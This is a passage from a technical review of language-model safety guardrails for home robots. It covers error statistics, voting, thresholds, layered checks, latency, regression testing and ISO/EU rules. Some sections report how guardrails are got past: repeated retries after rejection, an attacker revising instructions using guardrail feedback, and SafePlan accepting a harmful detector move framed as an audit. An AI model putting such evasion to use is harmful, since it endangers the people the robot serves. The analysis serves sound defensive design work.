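| The labelling rules, who applied them and how often they agreed | The builder's own idea of danger may differ |
| How the team decided whether harm occurred, and the error rates of any scoring model | The harm rate may need correcting |

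The RoboGuard paper reports more of this information than most papers do. Ravichandran and colleagues give the system prompt, the temperature and top-p settings, and the plain wording of every harmful instruction, which helped a rival team repeat the test. But they identify the model only as GPT-4o, without a dated version, and report percentages instead of counts. A data file with one row per run, listing the behaviour, wording, label and verdict, would let readers group the rewordings and run paired tests.

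## What a variable judge requires of a robot's design

A guardrail's error rate on one check poorly predicts its error rate over a year of use, which also depends on how many checks the robot runs, what the robot does after a rejection, and what else could stop a dangerous action. Builders control these last three factors even when they can't change the model.

### Repeated checks, retries and votes

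Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of unsafe inputs and makes its errors independently. The chance of at least one miss in n unsafe inputs is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 63% for 100 inputs. A household that gives its robot 30 commands a day, one in a hundred of them unsafe, reaches that number in about eleven months. Across 1,000 such households, the guardrail would miss about 1,000 dangerous commands in that time.

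The errors may not be independent, though. If the missed 1% is always the same kind of hazard, such as a phone near water, a home where that hazard arises every week has no protection from it, and only homes where it never arises are unaffected.

Retries quickly raise the chance that an unsafe plan gets through. If a guardrail rejects an unsafe plan 90% of the time, the chance that the plan passes at least once in five independent submissions is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This can happen without anyone trying to defeat the guardrail. RoboGuard and RoboSafe both let the planner try again after a rejection, and Wang and colleagues warn that repeated replanning may still end in an unsafe plan.

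Taheri and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its instructions against three guardrails and see the guardrails' internal decisions after every attempt. Harmful plans got through in 17 of 210 cases, compared with 9 of 210 when the attacker had no such feedback. The attacker with feedback also had more attempts, so the experiment can't show whether the extra attempts or the extra information mattered more.

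A builder can limit retries by counting rejections per task and stopping after a fixed number. Keeping the model's output fixed for the whole task also helps. If RoboGuard writes new constraints for each revised plan, every retry gives the planner another chance of getting a weaker set. Writing the constraints once and applying them to every revised plan prevents this.

Some builders might instead run the check three times and take the majority verdict. If each run is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong when two or three runs are wrong, which has probability

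3e²(1 − e) + e³

The table compares this rule with a stricter one that blocks if any of the three runs returns "unsafe".

| Command | Error in one run | Error with a majority of three | Error if any "unsafe" blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, usually blocked | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous, usually allowed | 60% | 65% | 22% |
| Safe, usually allowed | 10% | 2.8% | 27% |

Majority voting removes noise but not bias, because it makes the model's usual verdict more likely even when that verdict is wrong. It therefore improves results on the first command and makes them slightly worse on the second. The stricter rule catches more danger in both cases, but it nearly triples the false alarms on the safe command, much as a lower threshold would.

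The real gain from majority voting is probably smaller than the formula suggests. In Larsen's refusal experiment, a majority vote of three should have raised agreement with the model's usual response from 90.3% to about 97%, but agreement reached only 94.8%. A likely reason is that the errors were concentrated in requests on which the model was nearly undecided, where voting helps least.

### Setting the threshold for the site

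If the guardrail returns a suspicion score, the builder can choose the threshold according to how bad each error is. Let B be the cost of blocking a safe command and M the cost of missing a dangerous one. When a command has probability p of being dangerous, allowing it has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is therefore better when

p > B / (B + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the guardrail should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

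A guard's score has to reflect how often commands in the home are unsafe. Suppose a guard is well calibrated on a test set where half the commands are unsafe, but only one command in a hundred is unsafe in the home. A score of 0.5 then means a 1% chance of danger in the home, so the usual threshold of 0.5 is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 999 times as bad, the right threshold would be about 0.09.

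Local data makes it easy to measure false alarms but not misses. The household in the earlier example would produce 1,000 commands in about a month, only about ten of them unsafe. To learn how many dangerous situations the guardrail misses, the builder has to stage some, and these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Tuning also can't make a model better at recognising danger. The general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested on robot plans had a separation of about 1.8. Under the two-curve theory, lowering such a model's threshold until it caught 95% of dangerous plans would also block about 44% of safe ones. RoboSafe's separation in the October benchmark was about 0.1, so no threshold would have made it a useful guardrail.

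### Asking a person

Some commands don't contain enough information for any model to judge them correctly. In the simulator test by Obi and colleagues, ten tasks were dangerous because of a fact the command left out, such as what a bottle contained. SafeGate blocked all ten, while SELP, a guardrail that derives constraints from the command's wording and cannot ask questions, authorised them all. But the test had no safe tasks, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

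How much a robot's questions burden people depends on how often it asks. At 30 commands a day, SafeGate's deferral rate on safe commands would cause between one and two unnecessary interruptions a day, while GPT-4o on its own would cause about 14. People interrupted that often may start approving commands without reading the questions, which would make the guardrail's measured recall meaningless. Obi and colleagues did not test how well people answer.

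It also matters whom the robot asks. If a child asks for the bottle and the robot asks the child whether what is in it is safe, the answer adds little protection. For some commands, the robot would have to ask a designated adult and wait, which is acceptable for a bottle in the fridge but not for a pan on fire.

### SafeGate's fixed rules

SafeGate works in six stages, which the bottle command can illustrate.

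In the first stage, a language model writes a hazard report. It considers the command alone, then adds the surroundings, and then what the robot knows about the user. At each level it looks for four kinds of hazard: physical injury or damage, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences after the task ends. It labels each hazard with its severity, whether the robot can prevent it, and the model's confidence. It also lists missing facts, in this case the contents of the bottle, and marks those critical to safety.

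The second stage matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library. Each template states the conditions that prevent one class of hazard, with blanks for the objects involved. SafeGate fills the blanks with the actual bottle and person. If no template fits, SafeGate marks the hazard as unmatched.

In the third stage, a program works down this list and applies the first rule that fits.

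| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| The robot cannot prevent a severe hazard | Reject |
| It is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard | Ask the user |
| A hazard has no template | Stop until someone writes one |
| A critical fact is missing | Ask the user |
| The model is unsure about a hazard of the highest severity | Ask the user |
| None of these | Authorise |

The bottle command meets the fourth condition, so the robot asks. If the user replies that the bottle holds water, SafeGate can repeat the analysis with the new fact and authorise the task.

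The fourth stage combines the matched templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. Some must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and some describe dangers that must never arise. For the bottle, the contract might require the cap to stay on during travel and the right person to be within reach before the handover. The planner receives these conditions in plain language and writes its plan.

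In the fifth stage, a program simulates the plan and tracks where objects are, what the robot holds, which doors are open and how close people are. If the plan breaks the contract, SafeGate sends it back for repair and rejects the task after a set number of failed repairs.

The last stage is a runtime monitor, which checks the contract before and after every action. It halts the robot at the first violation, and neither the planner nor any later action can cancel the halt. This closes the retry loophole but assumes that stopping is safe.

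SafeGate's rules always give the same decision for the same hazard report, but the language model may not write the same report every time. On another run, it might list the bottle's contents as unknown but not mark the fact as critical. If nothing else in the report triggers a rule, SafeGate then authorises the delivery. If the model also reports a hazard that has no template, SafeGate stops the task. The model's output still varies, but the variation is easier to inspect because it now arises in the labels rather than in the verdict itself.

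When SafeGate asks the user a question and repeats its analysis after the answer, the model writes a new report that may omit a hazard it found the first time. A builder could prevent this by keeping every hazard from the first report unless the answer rules it out.

Obi and colleagues ran SafeGate only with GPT-4o, so their results don't show how much the fixed rules would protect a builder who switches models. Their main benchmark also covered only the first three stages. They describe trials of the contracts and the runtime monitor on a physical robot as successful but give no counts.

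Removing the language model would eliminate its variability, but also its ability to interpret context. AgentSpec missed most of the danger in its tests, probably because it lacks that ability.

### Layers that fail in different ways

If two guardrails each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous plans get past both. If each also blocks 10% of safe plans, the pair blocks 19% of them. The benefit shrinks when the guardrails tend to miss the same plans. If the second misses half of the dangerous plans that the first missed, 5% get through, while most of the extra false alarms remain.

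Adding checkpoints doesn't guarantee that they are independent. SafePlan, an earlier guardrail by several of SafeGate's developers, screens the instruction, writes a specification, makes a plan and then checks the plan against the specification. Taheri and colleagues instructed it to move the carbon monoxide detector. The screening step accepted this as a routine audit, and the move became the goal in the specification. The final check therefore confirmed that the plan carried out the harmful instruction.

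RuleGraph, the guardrail by Taheri and colleagues, gives each safety rule its own cycle of planning, judging and revision, then merges the plans and judges them again. The judge never receives the planner's explanation, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. When the team replaced the separate cycles with one for all the rules, correctly handled household instructions fell from 81 to 65 out of 97, and harmful plans rose from none to two. The fall in correct handling is good evidence that separate cycles help. But in the main tests every part of RuleGraph used GPT-4o, so a hazard that GPT-4o doesn't recognise could get past all of them.

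Kim and colleagues argue for layers that differ more fundamentally. A decision gate checks whether a plan makes sense in context, and an action gate enforces physical limits on each movement. The action gate doesn't need a language model, because it works with measured quantities such as speed, force and distance. It applies the same limits even if the decision gate has approved a bad plan.

Physical limits on a robot can reduce harm whether or not it understands the task. Halving the speed of a robot arm, for example, cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so a collision is less likely to injure someone, whatever the instruction was.

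The main objection to relying on physical limits is that they can't detect a harmful purpose, such as delivering drain cleaner to a child. The decision gate may be the only protection against poisoning, fire and water damage. Builders can prevent some of these hazards with equally simple rules, such as never letting the robot open the cupboard that holds cleaning products. That rule would also stop the robot from fetching a sponge from there, but it wouldn't vary with the model or the prompt.

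Layers can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues describe a robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children might reject the plan and freeze the robot, leaving it holding the pan beside the child. Kim and colleagues propose a separate monitoring layer that responds to the hazard by increasing the distance the action gate must keep, for example from 0.3 metres to 1 metre. The decision gate lets the robot continue unless the action gate reports that it can't keep that distance. The robot then slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan somewhere else.

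This is a convincing argument against SafeGate's halt as the only response to danger. However, Kim and colleagues present a position paper without an experiment, so the benefit of their design is unmeasured. They also admit that two language models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes. Replacing one of two language-model gates with a physical limit avoids that problem, but only for the hazards the limit covers.

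### How long the checks take

Wang and colleagues measured how much time each guardrail added on safe tasks, with GPT-4o as the planner. The middle column excludes time spent in the planner and the simulator. The last column is the total time with the guardrail divided by the time without it.

| Guardrail | Checking time per episode | Total time compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 0.00 s | 1.03 |
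| Llama Guard and EMBGuard (fine-tuned classifiers) | 0.12 to 0.60 s | 0.96 to 1.15 |
| RoboGuard (model writes constraints) | 7.59 s | 2.77 |
| MADRA (models debate) | 9.72 s | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe (model checks every action) | 22.81 s | 4.45 |

Some of the ratios fall below 1 because they include episodes that ended early when the guardrail blocked them. The delay for a task that runs to the end could be longer than these averages.

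RoboGuard takes 7.6 seconds to check a plan, and a person walking at normal speed covers about ten metres in that time. A plan that was safe when the check began may therefore be unsafe when it ends, and a language-model check this slow cannot respond to someone who steps in front of the robot. This is a strong practical reason for a separate action gate, which Kim and colleagues suggest could apply cautious limits while the decision gate is still working.

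Delay also limits the other remedies. Three RoboGuard checks in a row would take about 23 seconds, although a builder with enough computing power could run them at the same time. Episodes that RoboGuard blocked took up to 3.81 times as long as they would have with no guardrail, because each rejection set off another round of planning. Llama Guard, which read only the text of the command, blocked dangerous tasks in 2% to 6% of the unguarded time.

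### After a change of model, prompt or setting

Because small changes can alter verdicts, a builder should treat any change to a guardrail as a change to a safety component, like a new brake. Such changes include a new model version, an edited policy, a different temperature or reasoning setting, and a different processor. Changes elsewhere in the robot should be treated the same way, since a new planner may describe its plans differently and a new camera may miss different objects. In SafeGate, users can also change the safety rules by adding a hazard template.

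A new model can affect different guardrails in different ways. When Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, harmful plans got past RoboGuard more often, and the number that got past SafePlan rose from two to five out of 70. With a simpler guardrail, in which one model judged each plan and had it revised, the number fell from three to two. These numbers are so small that chance could explain each change, but they give a builder no reason to assume that a model that improves one guardrail will improve another.

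The builder should first fix the version of the checking model. A builder who runs an open model on the robot can keep the same file for as long as the hardware lasts. A builder who uses a hosted model depends on the provider, which may update the model behind a general name such as "GPT-4o" and may retire even a dated version. The builder should therefore have a tested replacement ready before the retirement date. The robot also needs a defined response if the service returns no verdict, such as putting down what it holds and stopping.

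The second precaution is a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of labelled commands after every change. The set should include safe, dangerous and borderline commands, as well as pairs in which changing one fact should reverse the verdict. The builder should run the test several times at the robot's own settings and decide beforehand which results would rule out the change. They should also compare the old and new versions command by command, because versions with the same recall can miss different dangerous commands.

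A short daily test can detect changes that a provider hasn't announced. If an update reverses 10% of verdicts on commands like those in the test, a test of 50 independent commands has a 99.5% chance of showing at least one reversal. Ordinary sampling also reverses some verdicts, so the builder has to know the normal reversal rate first and look for a rise above it.

Laboratory tests can't cover everything about a particular home or workplace, so a major change also needs a test on site. A cautious method is to let the new version judge live commands while the old version still controls the robot. People can then review the commands on which the two disagree, which would be 300 out of 10,000 at a disagreement rate of 3%. This finds new false alarms well but misses dangerous commands that both versions allow, so tests with staged hazards are still necessary.

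### What standards and the law require

Two international standards cover most robots of this kind: ISO 13482 for robots that assist people in homes and businesses, and ISO 10218 for industrial robots. Obi and colleagues adapted SafeGate's hazard categories mainly from ISO 13482. They state that they borrowed its concepts rather than the whole standard, so using SafeGate doesn't make a robot compliant.

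The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and in June 2026 its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval. According to ISO, the new edition covers service robots for personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. It considers the conditions under which robots and people touch, and adds information on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly.

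The latest edition of ISO 10218, published in 2025, is the first major revision since 2011. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that it adds explicit functional safety requirements and measures against cyberattack. The revision also brings in requirements for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

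IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, has four reliability levels for functions that a machine needs more than once a year. Even the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If a robot receives one unsafe command a week and its guardrail misses 1% of them, it will have one dangerous failure in about 16,800 hours, which is about six times the rate that level allows. To meet the requirement, the guardrail would have to miss fewer than about one unsafe command in 600, and showing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,800 independent trials without a miss.

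The comparison is only a rough guide, because those limits concern random hardware failures. Design faults are closer to a model's wrong verdicts, and the standard addresses them mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and test the system. Those requirements may be even harder to meet for a language-model guardrail. Engineers can trace a conventional safety program back to its specification line by line, but they can't do this for a model with billions of parameters that another company trained.

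In EU law, whether a guardrail performs a safety function depends on its intended purpose. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on machinery, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience do not count, and being part of a regulated product is not enough on its own.

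By that test, a language-model guardrail sold as protection against injury would very probably perform a safety function, even if it were unreliable. A planner intended only to carry out household tasks might not, even though its mistakes could hurt someone. A builder might be tempted to describe a guardrail as a convenience feature to avoid this classification, but could then hardly cite it as a reason to consider the robot safe.

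The EU's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines are still incomplete. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the 2026 amendment moves the main ones out of the AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for up to 18 months builders may have to meet its general health and safety requirements without specific requirements for AI. In the meantime, they can rely on standards written for the AI Act, where those exist and cover the same requirements.

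Some AI safety components will need approval from an independent body. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery for which this is compulsory, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

It is unclear whether the regulation's term "self-evolving behaviour" covers a language model that stops learning before the robot is sold. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation doesn't define the term. It could mean only systems that keep learning in use, or any system whose parameters changed during training. Most language-model guardrails would need compulsory independent assessment only under the broader reading. A guardrail that learns from the robot's experience would be hard to exclude under either.

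Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, notes that the regulation will also require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A new checking model could plausibly count as a modification if it changes which dangerous actions the robot blocks. The builder would then need evidence about the new version, not just test results for the old one.
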